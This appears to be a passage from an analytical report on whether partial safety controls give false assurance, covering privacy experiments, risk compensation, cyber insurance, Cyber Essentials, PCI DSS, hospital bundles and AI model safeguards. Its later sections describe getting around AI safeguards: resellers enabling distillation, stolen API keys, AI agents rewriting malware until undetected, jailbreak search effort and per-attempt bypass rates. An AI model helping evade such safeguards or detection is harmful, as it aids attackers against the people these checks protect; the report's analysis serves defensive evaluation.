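Resold access gives better evidence that a restriction caused people to look for a way around it. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes laboratories that got access through resellers so they could train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. These buyers had money and, like terrorists, were highly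 persistent. The case doesn't show how many less determined people gave up.

Some attackers don't buy access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only other people's API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key gives the attacker free computing power and makes the attack look like the work of the key's owner, so identity checks on new customers don't stop this kind of attack.

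Some attempts to bypass controls failed. A Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed each time.

Anthropic also found that the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one distillation case, none of it involved Fable or the Mythos-class models, which have stronger safeguards against harmful hacking. The safeguards may have stopped attackers or sent them to weaker models, but there was also less opportunity for misuse, because Anthropic released Fable only in June and gave fewer customers access to Mythos. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and they don't cover other companies' models. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites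 the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose those models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of attackers who seem to use several models, so a ban by one company may interrupt only part of an operation.

Defenders also switch to less restricted models. After attackers broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its security staff wanted a language model to help them read the attack records. According to the assurance company LRQA, they couldn't use the public hosted models, so they ran GLM-5.2, which had practically no guardrails, on their own machines. This also kept the data inside the company. When a control turns away people trying to repair the damage, counts of blocked attacks don't include that harm.

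Protection could also spread between AI companies, as it does between streets in the policing studies. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with other companies about the attackers it catches, and some criminals may avoid every large provider after losing an account at one. This probably works better against amateurs than against skilled groups. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it went undetected. When retrying takes so little effort, the terrorism results are a better guide than the policing results.

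### More control, more disclosure

The clearest experiments on how people behave when they feel safe are about privacy. In *Misplaced Confidences* (2012), Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein asked students personal questions, some more intrusive than others, and told them they could skip any.

In the first experiment, 132 students answered questions for a profile on a new campus website. The researchers told one group that they would publish every profile, and the other that they would publish a random half. The second group had half the chance of exposure but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. Brandimarte and colleagues think the random selection made students feel less in control. That is plausible, but people may also dislike uncertainty.

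The second experiment, with 200 students, also varied who could read the profiles. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if lecturers could see the answers. When publication was certain, lecturers' access made much less difference. The paper calls that smaller difference "barely significant", with a *p*-value of 0.052, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.39. One of the two numbers appears to be a misprint. The paper's argument holds either way, because it depends on the difference being small.

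The third experiment is the most relevant because it tested the effect of adding a control. The 134 participants answered ten questions about conduct such as stealing and drug use. Some knew only that the researchers might publish any answer they gave. Others had to tick a box before the researchers could publish anything, and a third group got a separate box for each question. A single box raised the share of answers that students gave and agreed to publish by about 25 percentage points, and separate boxes raised it by 36. In another group, the researchers also asked to publish each student's gender, age and country of birth, and every student agreed, although these details make a person much easier to identify.

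Students therefore published more when they had more control over publication. It is less clear that they did so because they felt safer. Adjusting for the students' reported worry about privacy reduced the increases only to 22 and 30 points, so reported worry accounts for about an eighth of the first increase and a sixth of the second. Students may also have taken the boxes as a polite request. Brandimarte and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't establish the right amount to disclose, and students who want to share their answers aren't necessarily making a mistake.

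Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that a control can change behaviour. They measure what students revealed on one occasion, but not whether anyone later used that information against them.

A company might give its staff a switch that stops a chatbot's provider from training on their conversations, and they might then start pasting in client contracts. The switch would prevent training on the contracts, but it wouldn't stop the provider from storing them or a thief from stealing them.

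### One precaution and then no more

The first control in a partial rollout may also make people less willing to build the second, a problem related to risk compensation.

The psychologist Elke Weber named this the single-action bias in 1997, after studying farmers in the American Midwest. Farmers who worried about climate change had typically taken one action in response, such as changing how they farmed or priced their crops, but rarely more than one. The action wasn't always the most effective one available. Weber thought that acting relieved the worry that had prompted it. She and her colleagues later found that farmers in Argentina who could store grain on the farm were less likely to use irrigation or crop insurance, which would have given them additional protection.

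This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody assigned grain stores at random and a farmer who has one may reasonably need less insurance. Similarly, a safety team that stops after its first control might have fixed the main problem, or might only feel that it has. Telling these apart requires knowing how much risk remained when the team stopped.

If the bias does apply to companies, it matters more to a partial rollout than reckless use does, because the case for starting with a few controls usually assumes the rest will follow. Committing to a date for the next control would help, since that commitment doesn't depend on anyone still being worried.

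### Levees, seat belts and bicycle helmets

Flood levees are the standard example of protection that leads people to put more in harm's way. The geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 that flood works in the United States encouraged people to settle on floodplains, which put more property at risk from floods too large for the works to hold.

If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 5% to 1%, average yearly losses return to their old level once the property behind it has grown fivefold. It probably takes less growth than that, because water that comes over a levee can arrive suddenly and run deep. Even if the yearly average were the same, a single flood would cause a much larger loss than before.

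American insurance rules add to the problem because passing the test for one control can remove the obligation to have another. If a levee meets the federal standard for holding back a flood with a 1% yearly chance, people behind it with federally backed mortgages generally no longer have to buy flood insurance. Yet over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of at least one flood bigger than that standard is about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). In a survey published in 2012, Jessica Ludy and Matt Kondolf found that even well-educated residents behind such a levee in Stockton, California, did not understand their risk of flooding.

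The survey of residents shows false assurance directly, because it compares what they believe with the actual risk. But neither the survey nor the growth behind levees proves that feeling safe caused people to build there, because governments put levees where people already want to live, and it makes sense to build more on land that floods less often.

The economist Sam Peltzman made the boldest claim about risk compensation in 1975, when he argued that safety rules for American cars had not reduced deaths overall because better-protected drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians. Brandimarte and colleagues similarly write that research suggests seat belts have increased deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. They cite only an article in *The Freeman*, a libertarian magazine, and a short piece about cycling in the *British Medical Journal*.

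Better evidence goes against the idea that seat belts make people drive more recklessly. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used the different dates on which US states made seat belts compulsory to estimate how belt use affected deaths. They found that belts reduced deaths among people in cars, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Reckless driving need not explain the shortfall, since official estimates can be too high for other reasons.

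Laboratory and road studies conflict most clearly on whether bicycle helmets lead people to take more risks. Tim Gamble and Ian Walker (2016) had 80 adults wear either a helmet or a baseball cap, telling them it was only there to hold an eye-tracking device. The participants then inflated a balloon on a screen, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it burst. Those in helmets took more risks, even though the helmet gave no protection in this task. But a systematic review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) found 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour, of which 18 did not support risk compensation, two supported it and three were mixed.

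Many of the helmet studies compare people who choose to wear a helmet with people who don't. Cautious people probably choose helmets more often, which would hide some risk compensation. The balloon experiment avoids this problem by assigning the headgear, but nobody in it could get hurt. On balance, the road evidence should count for more because it concerns the behaviour that injures people. Offsets seem common enough to look for, but usually too small to cancel the benefit.

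According to James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000), people are unlikely to compensate for a safety measure by taking more risks if they don't know it is there, if it doesn't affect them, if they have no reason to change their behaviour, or if rules or supervision leave them no freedom to change it. Ordinary users won't become more reckless because of a filter that silently blocks requests for weapons recipes, since they don't know it is there. Compensation is more likely when a coding agent advertises an automatic safety check, because the programmer sees the check, saves time by reading less of the code, and can usually do so without anybody noticing.

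### Labels on AI systems

Experiments on whether labels change how much people trust an AI system have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another that found no evidence of this. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on automated investment services, mentions a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such services called an adviser's certification very important. Investors who say this may still ignore certification when they choose an adviser.

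One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", beyond which a label adds nothing because users already trust the system. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes labels as raising trust only when a system seems less trustworthy than some threshold, while *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes them as working best for moderately trustworthy systems and losing their effect at both extremes. The first description implies a greater risk of false assurance, because safety labels would have the most influence on trust in the systems that least deserve it.

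*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter its users and take their side. Some participants saw no label. The others saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that it was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

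The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. Both warnings lowered trust slightly. The largest effect, on trust in the chatbot's morals, was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would be less trusting than a randomly chosen person who saw no label about 55% of the time. The warnings had limited effect on how far people followed the chatbot's advice. A company that tested its label by asking users how much they trusted the chatbot would therefore get false assurance that the label worked.

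Labels can also be wrong. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, participants readily lost trust in the labels when some images were mislabeled. Losing trust after a mistake is sensible, but it requires noticing the mistake, and most users of a certified AI agent cannot check its work.

A rise in trust is false assurance only if the system isn't really safer. An experiment to test whether a label makes people trust an AI system too much would have to vary both the label and the system's real error rate, then record how often people accepted wrong answers.

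## What insurance, breach and hospital data show about partial adoption

Studies of helmets and labels measure how people react to protection. Insurance and hospital records are more relevant because they show how much harm followed when an organisation had adopted some controls but not others. None of these records concern AI. Almost all the comparisons are between organisations that chose their own controls, so it is easy to mistake the effects of an organisation's generally careful habits for the effect of one control.

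### Security questionnaires and insurance claims

Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, has a self-assessment with hundreds of questions about an organisation's security. For Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023, its analysts matched the answers with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They counted both paid claims and reports of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each control they then calculated a "signal strength":

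signal strength = (chance of a claim without the control) ÷ (chance of a claim with it)

If 12% of companies without a control had a claim and 8% of companies with it did, the signal strength would be 1.5. A figure below 1 would mean that companies with the control were more likely to have a claim.

The highest figure, 5.58, was for tools that automatically enforce secure settings across a company's systems, but it is hard to take literally. About 96% of companies had such tools, and 9.6% of all companies had a claim. If both percentages describe the same companies, the figure implies that about 8% of companies with the tools had a claim, compared with about 45% of those without. The 4% without the tools probably lacked many other protections too. Marsh McLennan looked at each control without accounting for the company's other controls, and warns readers not to add or multiply the results.

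Two of the questions come close to testing a severity-first rollout. Companies that aimed to fix "critical" software flaws within a week had 36% fewer claims (a signal strength of 1.57). Those that aimed to fix "high" severity flaws, the next category down, within a week had 54% fewer (2.19). Only 24% of companies had the second target, while 53% had the first. Attackers do use flaws below the top category, so fixing those quickly may have helped. But companies with the second target are also likely to be well run in other ways.

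Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, gave the most striking result about coverage.

| Where the company requires a second factor | Signal strength |
|---|---|
| All remote access to the network | 1.25 |
| All administrator accounts | 0.85 |
| The most critical or sensitive data and systems | 0.84 |
| All three | 1.44 |

Companies that required multi-factor login for administrators were about 18% more likely to have a claim than companies that didn't. Companies that required it in all three places were 31% less likely to have one. Marsh McLennan concludes that multi-factor login has a strong effect only when a company applies it fully. That would fit the calculation with four entrances to one database, where the last control gave more protection than the first three together.

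The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. Marsh McLennan describes 0.85 as the result for a company that required a second factor only for administrators, but the ratio compares all companies that answered yes to that question, including those with all three requirements, with all that answered no. If 10% of the companies that answered no had a claim, a ratio of 0.85 means that 11.8% of those that answered yes did. If half of the companies that answered yes had all three requirements and a claim rate of 6.9% (10% divided by 1.44), the other half must have had a rate of 16.6%.

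A second factor on administrator accounts can hardly make a company that much easier to attack. Companies with more to steal may protect their administrators first, or some may have added the protection after an attack. Chance may also play a part, and the study gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals that would help rule it out. So the result is compatible with partial multi-factor login being either useless or moderately useful to companies that attract more attacks.

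### Half of the laptops, half of the benefit

The broker's later research measured coverage more directly for endpoint detection, software that watches each computer for signs of an intrusion. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) found that each additional 25% of workstations and laptops with this software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. If those reductions compound, protecting half the computers is associated with a 19% lower likelihood and protecting all of them with a 34% lower one. A company halfway through its rollout would then have slightly more than half the benefit.

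The two controls probably differ because of who chooses the point of attack. A criminal with a stolen password can try every login page until one lets him in without a second factor. A malicious attachment runs on whichever laptop the recipient uses, so the share of protected laptops directly affects the risk. This explanation is weaker for an intruder already inside a network, who can look for an unprotected machine. An average of 10% per step could also hide a small gain at first and a large one at the end. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) notes that full deployment had the strongest results, but that would also be true if every step brought the same gain.

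Another result from the same research is a reason for caution about all of them. Companies that rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a material cyber event, although a response begins only after somebody has broken in. Marsh suggests that planning encourages better security in general, and a quick response might also stop a small intrusion from becoming a claim. But it is at least as likely that well-organised companies both rehearse and avoid breaches. If good organisation can account for the 13%, it could also account for the 10% steps in endpoint detection.

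Marsh McLennan sells insurance and security advice, so it benefits when companies believe that more controls help. Companies also describe their own controls in the questionnaires, and some have a reason to exaggerate because insurers may refuse to cover companies that lack certain controls. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, over its answers about multi-factor login. Travelers said the company had claimed to use it for administrator access but used it only for the firewall. False answers of this kind put unprotected companies in the protected group, which makes a good control look less effective than it is.

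Customers and insurers also learn less each year from a company's statement that it has a control. *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) reports that the share of companies with endpoint detection rose from 82% to 91% between the 2023 and 2025 studies, and that multi-factor login became nearly universal. When nine in ten companies can truthfully claim to have a control, a customer or insurer needs to ask how many of a company's computers or logins it covers.

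### Cyber Essentials and the 92%

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has only five controls. Its designers had investigated attacks on several large organisations and judged that one or more of these controls would have stopped the attacks, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, the NCSC's head of industry assurance. Advisers suggested many more controls, but the NCSC kept to the original five, partly because each addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to adopt.

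The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) relies mainly on an earlier technical study and on insurance claims for evidence that the scheme's controls work. It does not measure whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches, because a single firm may go years without a breach and may not disclose one that happens.

The technical study is the source of an often repeated claim that the five controls stop 99% of common internet attacks, and that without them nothing is stopped. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such, Vidler and colleagues drew 200 software flaws at random from the public lists for 2013 and 2014. They modelled the networks of four small firms on paper and judged whether the controls would deal with each flaw, without carrying out any attacks. The controls fully dealt with 131 flaws (66%), partly dealt with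 61 (bringing the total to 96%) and did nothing about eight. The 99% figure also includes partial cases, but it covers only the flaws that applied to the four firms. DSIT wrongly presents it as a share of all 200.

"Partly" usually meant that the firm would be exposed until the software's maker released a fix, and safe after that. The zero for firms without the controls comes from the set-up, which assumed a network with none of them. The real firms had some of them. One of the four, a hotel, already had automatic updates and antivirus software.

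In the study, prompt updating helped against 87.5% of the flaws and anti-malware software against 10%, so a firm that could manage only one control would have done best to start with updates. In a survey of 17 small firms, however, updating was the least common measure in use, behind familiar ones such as firewalls and password rules. The study's ranking of controls depends on the choice of threat, because a list of software flaws favours the control that fixes them. Access control would have done better against a list of stolen passwords. The later journal version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene* by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, adds that the results depend on "almost-perfect adherence" to the scheme's guidelines, which a certificate does not guarantee.

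The insurance figures come from actual losses. DSIT cites 2022 data showing that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. By late 2024 the figure was 92%, according to the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. Uncertified organisations therefore claimed five times as often by the first figure and more than twelve times as often by the second. The scheme's five controls were the same, so such a large change may mean that the number of claims is small.

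Selection could produce much of the difference. Suppose careful firms have a 2% chance of a claim each year and careless firms 10%, and that the certificate changes nothing. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of the others are, certified firms would have a claim rate of 2.8% and the others 8.4%. Certified firms would then make 67% fewer claims even though the scheme prevented none. Firms that choose certification are unusual. According to The Record, fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in early 2024. Certified organisations in DSIT's survey thought they would have adopted the controls almost fully even without the scheme, giving scores between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10 for the five areas.

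Selection of this kind can't easily explain all of the 92%, because careful firms would have to be at least twelve times safer than careless ones. The controls probably account for some of the difference, and some may come from firms that forget they hold a free policy and never claim on it. The government can't check the figure against its own records. In a parliamentary answer, *Cybercrime* (Narayan, 2025), the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents, then cited the 92% as grounds for confidence in the controls.

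Certified organisations do suffer serious attacks. The Scottish Environment Protection Agency held Cyber Essentials Plus, the tier with a technical audit, when it was attacked in December 2020, and it was still recovering two years later. One breach can't show how often the scheme fails, but a buyer who took this agency's certificate as proof against common attacks would have been wrong. *Mind the security gap* (Cooper, 2023), a master's dissertation, examined the scheme's questions and tests one by one and concluded that neither tier could serve as independent assurance.

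### Do certified firms become complacent?

In a survey by DSIT's contractor, 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate rated their concern about a successful attack in the next year at an average of 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for 516 organisations that had never had one. If a short list of controls gave firms a false sense of security, certified firms should be less worried than uncertified ones.

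Of the certificate holders, 76% said they had taken steps beyond the five controls, the opposite of the single-action bias that Elke Weber described in farmers. But the question did not cover timing, so some may have taken those steps before they applied. Holders may also have been worried about attacks before they joined, because firms that handle government data often need a certificate and have more reason to expect an attack. Only 16% of holders gave better security as their main reason for joining, while 35% named a contract that required it.

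Confidence was nearly the same in both groups. Among certificate holders, 97% were confident that they were protected against a common, unsophisticated attack, compared with 92% of firms that had never had a certificate. The uncertified firms were more likely to say they were "very confident". DSIT attributes this to overconfidence, which is plausible, since about half of the certified firms interviewed said the process had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about. But nobody tested either group's defences, so the survey can't establish which firms were overconfident. The results do count against the idea that firms simply relax once they are certified.

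The firms' customers are a greater concern. Cyber Essentials was the only outside check on security for 53% of certificate holders, so a customer would often have no other evidence to rely on. Among certificate holders, 75% had more confidence in suppliers that were also certified, and 48% saved time on checking them. Yet only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to tell. Customers are therefore checking suppliers less because of a certificate whose effect most of them can't observe.

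### Breaches at companies that met the card standard

The payment card industry has a stronger claim for its all-or-nothing standard, PCI DSS. Verizon, which investigates breaches and assesses compliance, reported in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* that in ten years of investigations it had not found one company that was fully compliant when it was breached.

Full compliance was rare, which explains some of this. When Verizon checked companies between their annual assessments in 2014, only 20% met every requirement. If compliance made no difference, a breached company would still have had an 80% chance of being non-compliant. The probability of ten breached companies in a row being non-compliant would then be about 11%, but for 20 in a row it would be only about 1%. Verizon investigated far more than 20 breaches, so chance doesn't explain the result.

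Hindsight might explain why investigators find that breached companies were not compliant. An investigator who knows how the thieves got in will look hard at the control that should have stopped them, and there are so many requirements that the company has usually neglected one. Companies that have not been breached get less scrutiny. Card companies have also changed their judgement of a company's compliance after a breach. Heartland Payment Systems passed its assessment in 2008, the same year thieves were taking card data from its network. Visa removed it from its list of compliant companies in March 2009 and said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. If compliance can be withdrawn after a breach, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

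Customers have to rely on a company's certificate because an investigation comes only after a breach. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its tills. Verizon found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. The standard may well protect companies that keep to it. If so, most of the false assurance would come from assuming that a company that passed is still compliant months later.

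### Reliable steps against infection

Hospitals have better data on partial adoption, because they count both the precautions and the infections. A central line is a tube that doctors place in a large vein to deliver drugs or fluids. Bacteria that enter along it can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. American hospitals promote a "bundle" of five precautions, all of which they are supposed to take every time: cleaning hands, using full sterile gowns and drapes, disinfecting the skin with chlorhexidine, choosing a safer vein, and checking daily whether the patient still needs the line.

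Furuya, Dick and colleagues (2011), in *Central Line Bundle Implementation in US Intensive Care Units*, surveyed 250 hospitals and compared the answers with infection rates. Of 415 intensive care units, 49% had a written policy on the bundle. The policy by itself made no difference to infections, and neither did monitoring if staff followed the bundle less than 95% of the time. Infections were lower only in units that had a policy, monitored whether staff followed it and found that they did at least 95% of the time. Only 35 units reported meeting all three conditions.

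The same study also found fewer infections in units that reliably took any one of three precautions, so it does not clearly support an all-or-nothing rollout. The researchers left chlorhexidine out of this comparison, and hand washing was a separate question. They estimated that an average unit taking none of the three reliably would cut infections by 38%, from 2.7 to 1.7 per 1,000 days of line use, if it started taking one. Units that took every precaution did not have significantly fewer infections than the rest.

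Adoption can be partial in how often staff carry out a step, which the 95% measures, or in how many steps they carry out, which the 38% measures. A unit that uses full sterile drapes for every patient but neglects the rest of the list resembles those with fewer infections, while one that attempts the whole list and completes it for three patients in four resembles those with no detectable benefit. For a hospital with limited staff, this favours making one precaution routine before adding the next.

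The 95% threshold is somewhat doubtful. If a step prevents 38% of infections when staff always do it, doing it for 85% of patients should prevent about 32%, and there is no obvious reason for the benefit to vanish. Hospitals reported their own compliance, so units that claimed 85% may have managed much less. Only 27 units reported between 75% and 94% compliance with the bundle. Infection rates vary so much between units that the average for those 27 is uncertain by about one infection per 1,000 days either way, which is half the typical rate, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

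The 38% figure is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 68%. The comparison between units that did everything and all other units is even less informative, because very few units did everything and many of the others already did one step well. It doesn't show that the remaining precautions are useless.

Furuya and colleagues made one check that the insurance studies lack. They found that units that followed the bundle did not have less pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which the bundle does nothing to prevent. If good units simply did everything better, or hospitals reported all their results too favorably, those units should also have had less pneumonia. This makes it more likely that the precautions themselves reduced the infections the bundle targets.

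Studies of single hospitals show that infections can fall even when compliance with a bundle is far from complete. In *The impact of central line insertion bundle on central line-associated bloodstream infection* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2014), staff at a Taiwanese hospital completed all four steps for only 55% of insertions, yet infections fell from 17 to 6 between comparable ten-month periods. Only the sterile gowns and drapes had a clear link to fewer infections. Staff washed their hands every time and almost always used chlorhexidine, so the study could not detect what those two steps contributed. Padilla Fortunatti (2017), in *Impact of two bundles on central catheter-related bloodstream infection*, found that infections fell by more than half in a Chilean unit where compliance with the daily-care steps was 63%.

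An Italian hospital, by contrast, trained 260 staff but never completed the bundle for a single patient, because budget cuts prevented it from buying large sterile drapes. *Implementing an extensive central venous catheter bundle* (Raglio, van der Kooi and colleagues, 2013) reports that compliance with the other steps rose from 80% to 91% but infections did not fall. The drapes were part of the one step that had mattered in Taiwan, but their absence may not explain the result, since the Italian unit's infection rate was already low.

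A drop in infections at a single hospital may also have other causes. In England, infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to about 1.5 per 1,000 days during a national programme to copy a successful American bundle. The programme's evaluation, *Matching Michigan* (2013), found that infections were already falling before units received the training and did not fall faster afterwards.

### Surgical checklists, completed and half-completed

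Surgical checklists allow a comparison within one hospital, because staff complete them for only some patients. The World Health Organization's version, introduced in 2008, has the team stop before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

Wilton van Klei and colleagues (2012) studied about 25,000 operations at a Dutch hospital before and after it adopted the checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 0.44 times the pre-adoption odds when staff completed the checklist, 1.09 times when they partly completed it, and 1.16 times with no checklist. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable from 1, so a partly completed checklist appeared to give no benefit.

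Emergencies may explain part of this. A team is more likely to skip questions when a patient is bleeding heavily, and that patient is more likely to die whatever the team does. The researchers adjusted for urgency and illness, but hospital records don't include everything a surgeon can see. Erik Mayer and colleagues (2016) found a smaller benefit in five English hospitals. Complications affected 11.2% of patients whose teams completed all three parts and 16.9% of other patients, with no difference in deaths. Both studies still support completing the list. One plausible reason is that the pause before the first cut can catch an operation on the wrong side of the body, and later questions can't make up for skipping that pause.

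Official completion rates may be a poor guide to what staff actually do. Shauna Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital whose records showed that staff had completed the pre-surgery checks every time. The teams carried out an average of four of the 13 checks and never did all of them. This is one of the clearest cases of false assurance in the hospital research, because a manager reading the records would have believed that every check was being done.

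It may also explain a disappointing result from Ontario, where the province made hospitals report their use of checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared 101 hospitals before and after adoption. Nearly all reported very high compliance, but deaths within 30 days fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Either checklists do less than the earlier studies suggested, or many teams marked them complete without properly doing the checks.

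### Bacteria don't look for the missing step

The hospital results apply best to AI accidents. Suppose a company's agent sometimes misreads an instruction and tries to delete the wrong files. These mistakes are no more likely when nobody is checking. If people properly review 95% of deletions, they can catch most of the errors, which helps even if the company has no other control. For such accidents, the infection studies support doing one thing reliably before starting on five.

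Unlike bacteria, an attacker can keep trying. Suppose he hides instructions in web pages to make the agent delete files, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the reviewer. After 20 attempts, his chance of at least one success is 64%. Stopping 95% of attempts would be excellent against bacteria but is quite poor against him, so a second independent control is much more valuable here than it was in the intensive care units. Partial coverage also works better against accidents than against attackers. A tool that warns employees before they paste client data into a chatbot should prevent accidental leaks roughly in proportion to the number of employees who have it, like endpoint detection on laptops. A filter against weapons recipes on only some access routes is closer to multi-factor login on only some accounts, because an attacker can look for an unprotected one.

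The hospital percentages don't apply to AI governance. A sterile drape blocks the same bacteria from one year to the next, but a company may replace its AI model several times a year, and each new model can make different mistakes.

That turnover also makes it hard to collect comparable data on AI. At the claim rate in Marsh McLennan's first study, a researcher would need to follow about 1,400 companies with a control and 1,400 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a 31% reduction in that rate. If serious AI incidents affected 1% of companies a year, each group would need about 14,000. Counting smaller events would be quicker. Hospitals divide infections by days of line use. A company could similarly count wrong deletions per 10,000 agent actions while switching on the approval step for a random half of its low-risk tasks.

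## What tests of AI models show about safeguards for selected risks

Tests of AI models produce results much faster than incident records do, because a tester can attack one model a thousand times in a week and count how often its safeguards fail. The best-protected models have become much harder to misuse for weapons and hacking, the risks that developers have prioritized. Testers have studied other harms less, and in some experiments on those harms, controls did nothing or improved only the metric people were tracking.

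### The effort needed to break in

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for a range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request. Experts at the UK's AISI look for universal jailbreaks and record how long the search takes.

AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the search for a way around safeguards against biological misuse took 40 times as long in one leading model as in another released six months earlier. The report covers two years of tests, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The obvious explanation is that safeguards improved, but if the two models came from different developers, part of the difference may reflect how careful each company was.

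A ratio also doesn't show how long it took to find a universal jailbreak in the first place. Forty times ten minutes is less than seven hours, while forty times a week is about nine months. The added time protects best against people working alone, because only the person who discovers the jailbreak has to spend it. If they share it, the next user needs a few minutes, until the developer notices and blocks it.

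AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Protection varied substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* adds that the weaknesses were particularly outside heavily defended areas such as biological misuse. One would expect this pattern if developers put most of their effort into the risks they consider worst.

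FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). A better-funded attacker might still succeed against those two. The developers of the weaker models could probably close much of the gap with existing methods, since the minimum standard FAR.AI published alongside the results consists entirely of defences that other developers already use.

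Newer models' safeguards still fail occasionally. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a company that tests AI models, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. For chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once, and a 95% chance with Neon. The attacker's chances would be lower if the developer banned the account after ten attempts, and higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

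### What Claude Fable 5 hands to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, has safeguards for selected risks. Classifiers check every prompt and flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) or building cutting-edge AI. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 can then refuse the request or hand it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a message about the switch.

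Most of these topics match the severe risks in company frameworks. Distillation is partly a commercial concern, but a copy trained this way may also lack the original's safeguards.

Passing a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 is less restrictive than refusing it. A biology student still gets an answer, and someone planning an attack gets whatever help Opus 4.8 would give, which is less than Fable 5 could give but may be more than nothing. The safeguards don't remove the model's underlying ability. Anthropic sells the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The main control on this group is Anthropic's decision about whom to admit.

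According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's testing found no universal jailbreaks, which is consistent with FAR.AI's result. By contrast, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025.

Anthropic also said that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them conservatively, so they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The trigger rate is useful to customers but indicates almost nothing about how well the safeguards protect against misuse. Suppose two sessions in 10,000 come from people seeking a weapon, and the classifiers flag 400 sessions. The trigger rate would be 4% whether they caught both dangerous sessions or neither.

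The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's September announcement that it had "improved our safeguards", which meant that users were less likely to trigger them, not that the safeguards were stronger. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that medical and biology questions would bring 85% fewer interventions, and that some users could see roughly 60% fewer for cybersecurity. If 200 of the 400 flagged sessions were about biology, an 85% cut would leave 30, which could still include the two dangerous ones. The change may therefore not have reduced protection, but it may also have let one of the dangerous sessions through. Finding out would require comparing the share of dangerous requests missed before and after the change.

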